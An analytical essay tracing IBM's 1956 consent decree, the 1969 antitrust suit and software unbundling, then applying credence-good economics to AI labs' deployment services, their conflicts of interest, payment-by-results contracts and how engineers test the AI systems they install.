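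Section VIII did not cover most of the advice IBM gave. It defined service bureau business as preparing accounting, statistical and mathematical information and reports for others for a fee. The Justice Department's 1995 memorandum describes an early test of that definition, a contract under which IBM supplied staff, facilities and programming to the Office of Naval Research. In 1957 government lawyers concluded that this was not service bureau business, because the Navy only reimbursed IBM's costs and paid no fee. The work of IBM's systems engineers, who helped customers at no separate charge, fit the definition even less.

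The settlement that separated IBM's service bureaus also extended this bundle of machines and free advice to a new group of customers. IBM now had to sell its machines as well as lease them, and Section VI of the decree required it to give buyers the same free services as customers who leased, apart from repairs.

It is hard to tell how well IBM kept to the rules. The Justice Department told an appeals court in 1997 that the government had investigated a number of complaints but had never filed an enforcement action under the decree in more than forty years. In 1968 the government decided that two IBM services, which let customers share a computer from their own terminals, belonged in the subsidiary, and IBM moved them there. The government then began to investigate whether the services' prices covered their costs, but it set the question aside in 1971 because of its larger case against IBM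 and never answered it.

### The sale, IBM's return and the end of the rules

Control Data, a rival computer maker, sued IBM in December 1968, partly because it believed the Justice Department would not act, according to Time's *Computers*. The companies settled in January 1973. IBM sold the Service Bureau Corporation to Control Data for $16 million, roughly a quarter of its market value, according to Showalter and Edelson's 2025 law review article, *Captured Innovation*. IBM also agreed to stay out of the service bureau business for six years. The settlement gave the government what it had asked for in 1955.

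The bureau's new owner, Control Data, also made computers but was not bound by the 1956 rules. Baase reported in Reason that Control Data expected the business to be much more profitable without them. If Control Data was right, the rules had substantially reduced the profits of IBM's subsidiary, though the buyer's forecast is weak evidence of that.

The settlement also harmed people outside it. The bureau's employees could not return to IBM for six years, and some attempted a class action over lost opportunities, according to the Hagley archive. Control Data had built a large database of evidence about IBM's conduct, which the Justice Department and several other companies suing IBM had expected to use. As part of the deal, Control Data gave the database to IBM, which destroyed it. The Telex case made IBM's internal ratings public that same year, but a private settlement can keep such evidence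 from everyone outside it.

IBM returned to computer services in 1982, three years after the ban expired, with a network that let customers use programs on a central computer. IBM told the government its plans. The government did not require a separate subsidiary, although it had required one for similar services in 1968. IBM then expanded into running customers' computer operations, writing their programs and providing standby computers for emergencies.

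In May 1991 IBM voluntarily moved these services into a subsidiary, Integrated Systems Solutions Corporation (ISSC), and said it would follow Section VIII. That allowed ISSC to process cheques and insurance claims and produce reports for a fee without breaching the decree. INPUT (1991), a research firm, thought the move made IBM more flexible and warned, "Competitors beware!" It noted that ISSC would also sell consulting and systems integration, more than IBM's earlier units of this kind had offered, so a rule meant to restrict IBM gave it a way to sell more kinds of service.

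Services were becoming central to IBM's plans. In *U.S. Will Not Fight I.B.M. on Court Ruling*, David Yoffie of Harvard Business School told the New York Times that IBM had been describing services as central for four or five years. In June 1994 IBM asked the court to end the whole decree. Two rival service companies, SunGard and Affiliated Computer Services, asked to join the case, according to the Justice Department's *Consolidated Opposition of the United States to Motions to Intervene*.

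The government agreed in 1995 to end Section VIII for several reasons. ISSC had become the second largest provider of computer services, but the government had no evidence that it dominated any one service. Other computer makers could set up service companies or form partnerships with independent ones. The government also said that customers had become more sophisticated, which made a service business less useful to IBM as a sales tool. It gave no figures for this last reason, which matters most for assessment.

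The 1956 definition was also outdated because it did not cover consulting, management services or standby computers, which made up much of what ISSC sold. Ending the rules might lower prices by letting IBM and ISSC work together more closely. IBM claimed that the rules had made it charge ISSC over $200 million more for hardware and software in 1994 than it otherwise would have, but the government could not confirm that figure.

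The remaining worry was that IBM might charge more to rivals that had to buy its mainframes or mid-sized computers to compete with ISSC. The government relied on other parts of the decree to prevent this. No public comment changed its mind, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Partial Judgment Termination* (1996), and the court ended Section VIII on 17 January 1996. That July, the government and IBM agreed to phase out the rest of the decree by July 2001.

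### The suit of 1969

The government filed its second big case against IBM on 17 January 1969, the last business day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, accusing it of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. Two of the charges concerned IBM's bundling of hardware, software and support at one price. The government said that this had limited the growth of independent companies that sold software and support, and that IBM had used its stock of programs and its free help to win particular customers from rivals.

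The government's other charges were that IBM brought out computers with unusually low expected profits wherever competitors were doing well, announced models that it probably could not deliver on time, and gave universities large discounts. In a 1974 statement of the issues, the government repeated its claim that IBM gave away software services to keep or increase its market share, although by then IBM had been charging for much of that help for four years.

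The government wanted a court to split IBM into several companies, a much harsher remedy than the 1956 rules. The case took six years to reach trial, and the trial ran from May 1975 to June 1981. The Reagan administration put the government's costs at up to $13.4 million, according to *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* (Feder, 1982). On 8 January 1982 William Baxter, the assistant attorney general in charge of antitrust, dropped the case as "without merit".

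The dismissal does not prove that IBM had no monopoly, though people often take it that way. Having a monopoly is not itself illegal under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. The government must also show that the company won or kept its monopoly power by unlawful means. IBM argued along the lines of the common reading in 1995, when it wanted the old decree ended, but the Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) quotes Baxter's remarks at his press conference, which do not support IBM.

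Baxter thought the government had failed to prove that IBM used unlawful means. He called the evidence "very, very weak" and said IBM had won its market share legally. On the other half of the test, monopoly power, he said that IBM had a very large share of the market and that "it would not be impossible to say that IBM has a monopoly position", but he called the question debatable. His decision therefore left open whether IBM had market power, the ability to raise prices without losing much business.

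Edelstein, who also presided over this suit, said in court that the dismissal was not a ruling on any part of the case. Baxter then refused IBM's request to end the 1956 decree but authorised an investigation into whether to end it. The investigation closed without action after IBM failed to supply the information the government had asked for. The Justice Department had an interest in stressing all this in 1995 because it was arguing against IBM, but Baxter's words come from a transcript.

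The dismissal counts in IBM's favour on conduct. After thirteen years, the government's head of antitrust thought the government had not proved that the bundle, or anything else IBM did, was unlawful. The case never covered whether the bundle had made it harder for customers to judge what they were buying.

### Did the threat of a lawsuit cause the unbundling?

In December 1968, a month before the government sued, IBM decided to separate its prices. The lawsuit therefore cannot have caused the decision, but fear of a lawsuit could have.

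Two members of IBM's task force thought antitrust pressure led IBM to unbundle its software and services. Hugh Williams told the Computer History Museum in 1985 that IBM mainly wanted to avoid a suit by the Justice Department, but was also responding to Control Data's suit and, to a small extent, to suits by software companies. He said "there was no positive motivation" and that IBM would have put the change off for another five years if it could. Burton Grad agreed that IBM saw no market for software at the time.

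This is good evidence about IBM's motive. Both men helped to plan the change, and by 1985 the government's case was over, so they had little reason to flatter or protect the company. But they were recalling events sixteen years later, and Williams said he could not speak for the corporation. They could describe why IBM acted when it did, but their accounts don't show what would have happened later without the threat.

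Tim Wu's *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* makes the fullest case for the benefits of the suit. Wu, a legal scholar, argues that a company behaves better while the authorities are watching it, even if they never win in court. Burke Marshall, IBM's general counsel, told Thomas Watson Jr. that IBM would lose if it had to defend its bundled pricing, and Watson hoped that ending the practice would lead to a quick settlement. The suit went ahead anyway, and Wu argues that the continuing litigation kept IBM from going back to a single price.

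In 1983 Fisher, McKie and Mancke, the economists whose history IBM had used in its defence, suggested instead that IBM's main motive was to cut the cost of supporting customers. Wu thinks Watson's later memoir and the recollections of insiders showed that they were wrong. Wu is more cautious about the wider effects, because other companies were already selling software, IBM's System/360 had given them a standard machine to write for, and no one can know whether software would have become a separate product anyway.

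Showalter and Edelson go further and credit the antitrust pressure on IBM with creating the modern software industry. They point out that some of this pressure came from private lawsuits. Companies such as Telex, Memorex and California Computer Products sued IBM through the 1970s, and although most of them lost, IBM had to defend its practices in court for a decade. IBM partly returned to selling programs as a package in the early 1980s, around the time the government's case ended. That fits their account, though one example is weak evidence.

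Their larger claim is weaker. They write that, to their knowledge, the United States had no independent software companies at the end of 1968. But Applied Data Research had been selling Autoflow since 1965, and they themselves credit the company with the first software patent, in 1968. They also argue that unbundling forced IBM to divide its software into parts with clear connections between them, which let outsiders build on it. But IBM had designed System/360 to be modular by 1964, so some of that work came before unbundling. Showalter was a lawyer in the Justice Department's antitrust division when the article appeared, which is relevant but no reason to dismiss it.

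The economist Richard Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, argues that IBM would have unbundled anyway. Programming took up a growing share of IBM's budget and staff because it did not get cheaper with scale as hardware did. Competitors had also begun to sell equipment that plugged into IBM's computers and ran on IBM's software. While the software was free, IBM had no good way to charge customers who used it with their equipment. Langlois argues that the main obstacle was that the law protected software too little for IBM to sell it safely, and that the antitrust threat only made IBM solve that problem faster.

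Langlois relies partly on the memoir of Watts Humphrey, who wrote that management wanted to unbundle for competitive reasons as well as to prevent a suit. But Humphrey also called the 1956 decree the "initial trigger", so by his account antitrust law played a role both early and late. IBM also kept its operating systems free, which fits poorly with the argument about rivals' equipment, since that equipment depended on them most.

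Langlois accepts that the threat of a lawsuit may have sped up the change, and Wu accepts that the change might have come without it. Williams's guess of five years is the only estimate of the difference the threat made from someone who was there. The threat best explains why IBM acted in 1968, but the evidence can't show that the software industry would have stayed small without it.

The 1987 figures that Wu quotes are more relevant to the supply of outside help. US companies that wrote programs to order took in $14.2 billion and companies that designed whole systems took in $7.1 billion, compared with $5.9 billion for packaged software. By then a customer could choose among many paid advisers and programmers, but many of them gained from recommending a project, just as IBM's engineers had. The figures don't separate the effect of unbundling from that of cheaper computers.

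### Did the suit raise prices?

Levy and Welzer (1985) object in *System Error* that the litigation made IBM's computers more expensive, though they accept that it may have discouraged bundling. A dominant company can charge less and keep its customers, or charge more and lose them slowly, since changing computers is costly. If it expects a court to take away part of its market anyway, it gains less by keeping prices low. Losing customers would even help its defence by making it look less like a monopoly.

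Levy and Welzer's evidence comes from three studies that compared IBM's prices with those of other makers after adjusting for features such as speed and memory. One study found that IBM charged 30% to 40% more than its rivals in 1967 and 30% to 35% more in 1971. Another put the difference for 1971 at 10% to 20%. Levy and Welzer's own study found that IBM charged 20% less than its rivals by 1981–83, when the case was turning in IBM's favor. IBM's share of the revenue of the 100 largest data-processing companies fell from 50% in 1968 to 31% in 1979, then rose to about 36% by 1983.

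The pattern fits the theory, but the studies don't show that the theory is correct. The earliest figures are from 1967, the year the government began to investigate, so there are no earlier prices to compare them with. The only study that covered both 1967 and 1971 found that IBM's extra charge had stayed level or fallen slightly after the suit began. The studies also used different methods, and Levy and Welzer mention no adjustment for the engineers, courses and programs that came with an IBM machine in 1967. Makers of compatible equipment were also taking customers from IBM in the 1970s, which would explain some of its lost market share even if its pricing plans hadn't changed.

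### What the remedies did for advice and testing

Section VIII was meant to make competition among service bureaus fair, and the 1969 suit was meant to open the computer market to other companies. Neither dealt with the quality of the advice customers received. Breaking up IBM might have left several smaller companies, each still sending its engineers to recommend its own machines. The only outsiders with a role under Section VIII were the court, which approved directors, and the accountants, who checked the books. The decree did not require anyone to check whether the bureau's reports were accurate or whether a customer needed the service.

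The 1969 case may even have led IBM to do less internal assessment. Wu cites the reporter Paul Carroll, who wrote that IBM's lawyers stopped executives from analysing the competition and stopped developers from buying rivals' machines to study. If Carroll was right, fear of creating evidence discouraged work like the internal ratings of System/360. Langlois, citing Watson's memoir, places more emphasis on rules about language, such as a ban on military metaphors in meetings.

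Some of the decree's conduct rules did more to help customers assess IBM's machines than the separate company did, although they too were written to promote competition. IBM could not forbid customers to experiment with its machines or attach other equipment to them, except where this would make maintenance much more expensive. It had to supply operating manuals to customers and give owners the technical documents that its own repair staff used. For ten years it also had to let customers end a standard lease after one year with three months' notice. IBM's defenders counted the right to return a disappointing machine among the advantages of leasing, but during those years the decree required IBM to offer it.

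## Advice from a company that sells the product

The labs' engineers help clients decide where they need AI, much as IBM's systems engineers once helped customers decide whether they needed a computer. OpenAI wrote that a typical engagement begins with a "focused diagnostic" of where AI can create the most value, which assumes that AI would help somewhere. The engineers who recommend where to use AI then sell it to the client. Economists have studied sellers in this position for decades, mostly in medicine and car repair, and have a fair idea of when their advice is honest.

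### Services that a buyer cannot judge

Economists call such a service a credence good. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot tell even afterwards whether it bought the right thing.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) presents a model that covers most of the earlier work. A customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment fixes, or a major one, which only an expensive treatment fixes, and doesn't know which. An expert examines the customer, recommends a treatment and provides it. Afterwards the customer knows only whether the problem has gone away. Since the expensive treatment fixes both problems, a customer who gets it for a minor problem is satisfied and never learns that the cheap one would have been enough. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this overtreatment. Undertreatment means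 providing the cheap treatment for a major problem, and overcharging means billing for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

Suppose a clinic has a backlog of paperwork because of a badly designed form. A better form would clear the backlog, and so would an AI system that fills in the old one. If the engineers recommend the AI system, the backlog disappears and the managers are pleased. Managers can see some of an AI system's failures, such as notes full of errors, so these systems are not pure credence goods. But it is much harder for managers to see what a simpler solution would have achieved.

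The expert gives honest advice without regulation when three conditions hold. Customers must be similar, both in how likely they are to have the major problem and in how much they value a solution. A customer who accepts a diagnosis must buy treatment from the same expert. The customer must also be able either to check which treatment it received or to hold the expert liable for providing too little.

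In this model, a supplier's prices determine whether its advice is honest. Say the new form costs the supplier $200,000 to provide and the AI system costs it $1.6 million. If it charges $300,000 for the form and $2 million for the system, it earns $100,000 from one and $400,000 from the other, so it recommends the system to everyone. Customers who know its costs can predict this. If it instead charges $600,000 for the form, it earns $400,000 either way and has no reason to lie. Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that suppliers do best by setting prices that earn them the same profit on either product. If customers can't check what they were given but can hold the supplier liable, suppliers charge a single price for everything, so they gain nothing by exaggerating the problem.

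AI deployment meets these conditions poorly. Clients differ a great deal, can walk away after the diagnosis, and rarely know the supplier's costs. Clients who don't know the costs can't tell which treatment earns the supplier more. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a later model by Hilger in which this ignorance alone rules out full honesty.

The model also leaves out the most important piece of advice, which is to buy nothing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assumed that treating the customer is always worth the cost, so their expert never has to give that advice, but an AI adviser sometimes should.

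### What a "no" costs the adviser

The figures in this example are invented. A clinic group is considering an AI system that would cost $2 million to build, of which the builder keeps 20%, or $400,000, as profit. The group then pays $3 million a year for four years to use the model. The lab keeps half of that, which is another $6 million.

| Who advises the clinic group | Profit lost by advising "do not deploy" |
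|---|---|
| A lab and its services arm, together | $6.4 million |
| An independent builder with a fixed price | $0.4 million |
| An independent builder that bills by the hour, if the project runs a quarter over | $0.5 million |
| An independent builder that also gets a 10% commission on model use | $1.6 million |
| An adviser that builds nothing but gets the same commission | $1.2 million |
| An adviser that sells only the diagnosis | nothing |

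The lab and its services arm have sixteen times as much at stake as the independent builder, entirely because of the profit on model use. Hourly fees give the builder little extra reason to recommend going ahead, though they do give it a reason to work slowly. Commissions matter more, since an adviser that takes a commission and builds nothing has three times as much to lose as a builder that takes no commission. If several labs pay the adviser the same rate, it has no reason to prefer one of them, but it still loses $1.2 million if the client buys nothing.

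With profits this large, the equal-profit prices in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model become absurd. The lab and its services arm would have to charge $6.6 million for the new form to earn as much from it as from the AI system. Dulleck and Kerschbamer noticed a milder version of this problem, which is that drivers won't pay a garage the same profit on a fuse as on an engine.

The $6.4 million is probably too high for most real cases because it ignores that money earned later is worth less and that a client who turns down one project may well use the lab's model for something else. The profit also goes to different companies. Ode, Anthropic's services venture, earns only the $400,000, while the profit on model use goes to Anthropic. The larger sum's effect on the engineers' advice depends on whether the lab can influence their targets and pay. That is easier for OpenAI, which controls its deployment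 company, than for Anthropic, which seems to hold a minority of Ode.

A shortage of engineers also helps. Fortune reported that Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, called it one of the most significant bottlenecks in business adoption of AI. If the services arm has a queue of clients, turning one down frees the engineers for the next, and the arm loses only the difference between the two projects. Dulleck and Kerschbamer half-jokingly advised customers to choose an expert with a long queue. But the queue doesn't remove the bias towards heavy use, because scarce engineers are a reason to recommend whichever project uses the model most. If the same engineers could build the clinic group a compliance tool that uses only $100,000 of the model a year, the lab and its services arm would earn $600,000 from it, compared with $6.4 million from the original system.

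### What happens when the same person diagnoses and treats

Cardiologists who can treat the patients they diagnose have a similar conflict of interest. *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care* (Afendulis and Kessler, 2007) studied elderly Medicare patients with coronary artery disease. Some had a cardiologist who could also provide surgical treatment, while others had one who could only diagnose. The first group cost more to treat, on net, and had similar health outcomes. That is roughly what overtreatment would look like, although the comparison depends on the two groups being alike in other ways.

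A study of Swiss dentists is more relevant to whether a client needs AI at all. Gottschalk and colleagues, whose work Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. Fifty (28%) recommended treatment anyway, more often when the patient seemed to have a lower social status. The other 130 gave honest advice, though they earned nothing from it. A conflict of interest distorted the advice of the 50, even though each had far less at stake than a lab does.

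Doctors have also changed their behaviour once they had something to sell. Baker found that US physicians ordered many more MRI scans after they bought scanners and could bill for the scans themselves. In India, undercover shoppers asked life insurance agents for advice, and in some cases as few as 5% of the agents recommended a suitable policy. The agents tended to recommend whichever policy paid them the highest commission.

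Not everyone responds to money in this way. Kerschbamer and colleagues set up a laboratory market to sort sellers by their motives, and fewer than a quarter behaved as economists' standard assumption about motives predicts. The rest were selfish in some other way or cared, in different ways, about how the buyer fared. Many forward deployed engineers probably want their clients to do well, but their goodwill matters less if managers elsewhere decide which projects to offer.

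Advisers also treat informed customers better. Balafoutas and colleagues took 348 taxi rides in Athens and found that passengers who seemed not to know the city got detours about twice as long as those of apparent locals. A community clinic buying AI is more like these passengers than a bank with its own AI specialists is. Knowing a little may not help, though. Scilog's *Misinformed consumers pay more* describes a German study of computer repairs in which customers who said nothing about the fault paid just under €40 on average. Those who named the fault correctly paid no less, and those who named the wrong one paid €90. A clinic manager who arrives with an AI plan from a magazine might do worse than one who just describes the clinic's backlog.

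### The price of separate advice

One solution is to buy the diagnosis from someone who doesn't sell the treatment, which is why many countries keep doctors and pharmacies separate. This works well when the diagnosis is easy to hand over, as with a prescription, but badly when much of the diagnosis happens during the repair. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced the term "credence goods" in 1973, pointed out that a mechanic who has opened a transmission to inspect it might as well fix it.

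AI deployment lies somewhere in between. To judge whether a model can draft a clinic's notes, someone has to study the records, talk to the doctors and try the model on real cases. That work is also the first part of building the system, so a client that hires a separate adviser may pay for some of it twice.

OpenAI can also argue that its engineers make better diagnoses because they know its models and what its next ones will do. This is the best reason to take a lab's advice. An independent adviser who last tested the models six months ago could easily tell a client that a task is impossible when it no longer is. But the engineers' knowledge is mostly about their own models. They may know much less about a rival's model or ordinary software, and they know no more than anyone else about whether a new form would solve the client's problem.

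Separate advisers make mistakes in the other direction, by recommending too little. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by the economists Greiner, Zhang and Tang in which volunteers played physicians and patients. When one physician made the diagnosis and another provided the treatment, overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%. Overall efficiency rose by about 5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. An adviser with no stake in AI deployment could talk a clinic out of a system that would have helped it. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the clinic never finds out how the system would have performed.

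Advice can also be hard to sell separately. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *Experts vs. Discounters* (2007) studies customers who take an expert's advice and then buy from a cheaper seller that gives none. An expert who expects this has less reason to make a careful diagnosis, or to share it. The remedy is to charge for the diagnosis, but many IBM customers balked when the company began charging for its engineers' time.

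A customer may be able to pay a separate adviser in a way that rewards accuracy. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Bester and Dahm in which the adviser earns less if it recommended the cheap treatment and the customer reports that it failed. The company that provided the treatment earns more by the same amount, so the customer pays the same total either way and has no reason to lie about the result. A clinic could try something similar by holding back part of an adviser's fee for a year. That would be harder to arrange with a lab's services arm, because it is both the adviser and the provider.

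### Reputation, rivals and discounted advice

A lab's strongest defence is that it depends on repeat business. In the example, the $6 million arrives only if the clinic group keeps using the system. If the group abandons it after a year, the lab and its services arm earn $1.9 million instead of $6.4 million, and other clients may hear about it. This gives the lab a reason to build something that clients keep, but not to say that a cheaper solution would have worked as well, because a client with a working system rarely finds that out.

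In another study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, Schneider tested how the prospect of repeat business affects garages. An undercover customer told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a regular garage, and told others that he was about to leave. Unnecessary repairs and missed faults were common in both cases, and there was no sign that the chance of more business made the mechanics more honest. But they charged about 37% less for the diagnosis when they hoped to see the customer again. A lab that charges little for its engineers to win years of model use is behaving in much the same way.

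Still, OpenAI and Anthropic have far more reputation to lose than a garage, and clients such as banks compare their experiences with one another, which a garage's customers seldom do. Reputation should deter the labs from failures that clients can see, such as a system that gives patients the wrong drug doses, but it should do less to prevent overtreatment.

Clients can also ask several labs to bid, but the evidence is mixed on whether competition makes experts more honest. German garages with more competitors nearby were less likely to cheat undercover testers, but the number of dentists nearby did not affect how dentists treated the Swiss patient. In a laboratory market with no way to check or punish sellers, letting buyers choose among them lowered prices but raised undertreatment from 53% to 73%. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that showing a computer repair shop another expert's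 opinion neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a reason to show a client that a rival's model is worse or more expensive, so competing bids from them should help the client choose a model and get a good price. But however hard the labs compete, none of them gains from telling the client that it needs no model. To hear that argument, the client has to invite a bidder who would profit from it, such as a seller of ordinary software, or pay someone for a neutral view.

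Most managers know that suppliers want to make a sale, and they can discount a seller's advice accordingly. Discounting protects a client from being misled, but if the lab's engineers would recommend AI to everyone, the client learns nothing from their recommendation and must rely on its own judgement. Telling customers about the conflict does not always help them discount the advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite Loewenstein and colleagues, who found that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice while making customers less likely to turn it down.

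### Payment by results

In November 2026 The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that Ode wants clients to pay according to what its systems achieve. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) reported that Ode has several dozen clients, most of which pay a fixed price and own the software they receive. Fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses, a share Ode wants to raise. One fixed-price client, the risk and compliance software maker LogicGate, paid a few million dollars for an AI agent that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer.

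Payment by results should make a supplier more careful about which projects it recommends, since it loses money on those that fail. How much more careful depends on whether it also profits from model use. Suppose a supplier spends $1.6 million of its own money building the clinic group's system. If the system works, it saves the group $5 million a year for four years, and the supplier gets a fifth of the savings, or $4 million. If it fails, the group stops using it after a year and the supplier gets nothing for its work. In both cases the group pays $3 million for each year of model use, half of which is profit for the lab.

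| Who gains or loses | If the system works | If it fails | Better off on average if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic group | gains $4 million | loses $3 million | 43% |
| Independent builder | gains $2.4 million | loses $1.6 million | 40% |
| Lab and its services arm | gain $8.4 million | lose $0.1 million | 1% |

With these numbers, the independent builder's interests almost match the client's, but the lab's don't, because a year of model fees covers nearly all the cost of a failed build. If the chance of success is 30%, the clinic group would lose $0.9 million on average by going ahead, while the lab and its services arm would gain about $2.5 million. The lab could close much of this gap by refunding the model fees when a system fails. It would then need a 27% chance of success to come out ahead, and the client would lose little from a failure.

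A laboratory experiment by Green, which paid participants under several of the schemes used for physicians, supports this. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that paying for each service greatly increased overtreatment, even when combined with a bonus for good results. A client that pays for every use of the model plus a performance bonus is using a similar combination.

Results-based contracts can go wrong in other ways. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) models experts who must solve the customer's problem but negotiate the price, as AI suppliers usually do. Such an expert can still gain by presenting a minor problem as severe. A supplier that takes a share of savings could likewise exaggerate how bad things were before it arrived. The outcome also depends on who measures the results.

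### Investors and consultancies on both sides

The private equity firms that fund both labs' ventures will also be the first to use them, according to Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026). These firms buy companies, try to make them more valuable and sell them a few years later. They can require the companies they own to adopt AI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) pointed out.

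When an investor owns part of both the client and the services arm, the client is not necessarily worse off. Suppose a private equity firm owns 60% of the clinic group and 10% of the services arm. If a useless system costs the group $5 million, counting the build and a year of model use, the firm loses $3 million through its stake in the group and gains only $40,000 from its share of the services arm's profit on the build. The firm therefore has a strong financial reason to want honest advice. It may also be better able than the clinic group to judge that advice, since it can compare results across many companies.

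This protection weakens when an owner plans to sell a company. Fortune reported that 85% of buyers now consider AI in a company's finance department when they value the company, and that companies without it risk a lower price. An owner who plans to sell in two years may want an AI system that impresses buyers, whether or not it saves money. The guaranteed return that OpenAI gives its investors also weakens the protection. If that return is in effect a payment for access to customers, a firm could accept a few poor projects in the companies it owns in exchange for a good investment. Executives at those companies may also find it hard to refuse a project. Finance chiefs at private equity-owned companies already face pressure from their owners to adopt AI, and one who doubts a proposal from Ode would be questioning one of the owner's investments.

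Private equity firms could provide their own check. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) described firms that have reportedly begun putting AI experts inside the companies they own. An expert who answers to the owner could challenge the services arm's engineers if the owner wants that, but could also be there to speed up adoption.

The consultancies' position is more awkward, because they usually own no part of their clients. The three that invested in OpenAI's deployment company also advise businesses on which AI to buy. Axios offered the generous reading that they will learn more about OpenAI's plans and can pass this on to clients. A consultancy's return on its stake probably depends little on any single recommendation. If the consultancies have the same terms as the other investors, one that put in $50 million would get at least $8.75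 million a year whatever it told any one client. Still, a client can't easily tell whether its consultant favours OpenAI because the model is better, because the consultant knows it best or because the two firms are partners. Even without a stake, a consultancy earns fees when a client goes ahead with a project.

Goldman Sachs is the only investor in both labs' ventures, so it has less reason than the other investors to favour either lab, though it gains when companies buy from either.

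### What the law covers

The law firm Foley & Lardner has reviewed how several laws on investors with interests on both sides of a deal apply to the labs' ventures. Its main concern, however, is that many of the private equity firms involved also own older software companies, which may lose customers as AI spreads. Such a firm could have a reason to steer its other companies away from an AI system that would replace that software.

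Many US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe a duty to the company's shareholders and can't simply act for whichever investor appointed them. In March 2025 Delaware gave companies a clearer way to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from lawsuits. In most such cases, courts won't undo the deal or award damages if a committee of at least two directors with no interest in it approves, or if a majority of the other shareholders freely vote for it. If a clinic group's main owner also had a large stake in the services arm, such a committee would let people with nothing to gain from the deal decide on it. But companies don't have to use this protection, and a group with a single owner has no other shareholders to vote. The directors may also know no more about AI than the clinic's managers.

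Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, restricts people from sitting on the boards of competing companies at the same time. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have ended or prevented more than two dozen such overlaps since 2022. In 2024, the Justice Department was reportedly examining shared board members among rival AI companies. Section 8 could matter if one investor sought seats on the boards of both labs' ventures, but it wouldn't affect a consultancy that holds shares in one venture and advises that venture's potential customers.

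Since February 2025, companies that report a large merger to the US government have also had to name certain investors with management rights and flag minority holdings in the same line of business. The antitrust agencies can therefore see more of who owns what, but a clinic choosing an AI adviser can't see these reports.

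## How a seller tests the systems it installs

Someone has to measure whether an AI system works, and when the client pays by results, the fee also depends on that measurement. In a lab's deployment, the engineer who built the system often does much of the measuring. In an interview for *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis of OpenAI described a project in Japan that uses AI to move a company's old software to newer systems. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what matters to it, the next building tests from the answers, and another writing the code that has to pass them.

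Engineers call such tests evaluations, or evals. According to OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* job advertisement, people in the role measure their success partly by whether customers put the system into use. A low test score could delay that. An engineer can get a high score without falsifying anything, because a test involves many choices, and usually several options are reasonable but give different scores.

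### What BBVA's figure leaves out

The accuracy of BBVA's credit-risk tool rose from under 60% to 80% after an OpenAI engineer helped rebuild it with agents that check other agents, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July 2026. An English summary, Wallstreetcn's *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment! Following Microsoft, OpenAI Establishes “FDE Company”* (2026), does not give the number of test cases, define accuracy or identify who marked the answers. OpenAI's Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers in July, so the engineer presumably came from OpenAI's in-house programme.

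Banks' statements about AI often contain this little information. Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised readers in *An agentic bank?* to be sceptical of claims about AI adoption because adoption has no clear definition and there is no good way to measure its return.

### Tasks, test cases and baselines

The engineer first has to decide what to test, because credit-risk analysis covers several jobs. One is pulling facts out of documents, which an earlier BBVA assistant called Credit Analysis Pro GPT did for the bank's analysts, according to OpenAI. Another is judging whether a borrower will repay. A tool could be right 80% of the time at the first job and little better than chance at the second.

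Good testing practice pushes engineers towards tasks that are easier to grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That is sound advice, but experts agree far more often on what a company's revenue was than on whether it deserves a loan. OpenAI described a similar gap between what was tested and what the client wanted at the bank Morgan Stanley, which ran evals on every proposed application. The bank hoped that faster access to information would help its advisers give clients better advice, but its first evals measured skills such as translating and summarising, not the quality of that advice.

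Anthropic's engineers recommend starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system have effects large enough for a small test to detect. A test that small can show whether a change helped, but it is weak support for a published figure. If BBVA had tested the old and new versions on 50 separate loan files each, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. With 500 files each, the range would be 14 to 26 points.

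The mix of cases matters as much as the number. If every file in the test belonged to a borrower who later defaulted, a tool that rejected everyone would score 100%. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem when they tested web search in Claude, and had to include questions that the model should answer without searching. A bank's archive also records outcomes only for the loans it made, not for the applicants it turned away, so a test built from the archive leaves out many of the hardest cases.

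Anthropic also advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few hand-graded ones, and to have Claude write extra cases from a few examples. This takes little effort and is often sensible. But if the system being tested also runs on Claude, the same model writes and answers the questions, and the test may lack cases that would confuse it.

The most common way to get too high a score is probably to reuse test cases. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a tool on the same 50 files and keeps the best. If all 20 are 75% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 86% by luck. The real effect is smaller because versions of one tool tend to make similar mistakes, but a fair score still requires files the engineer hasn't used.

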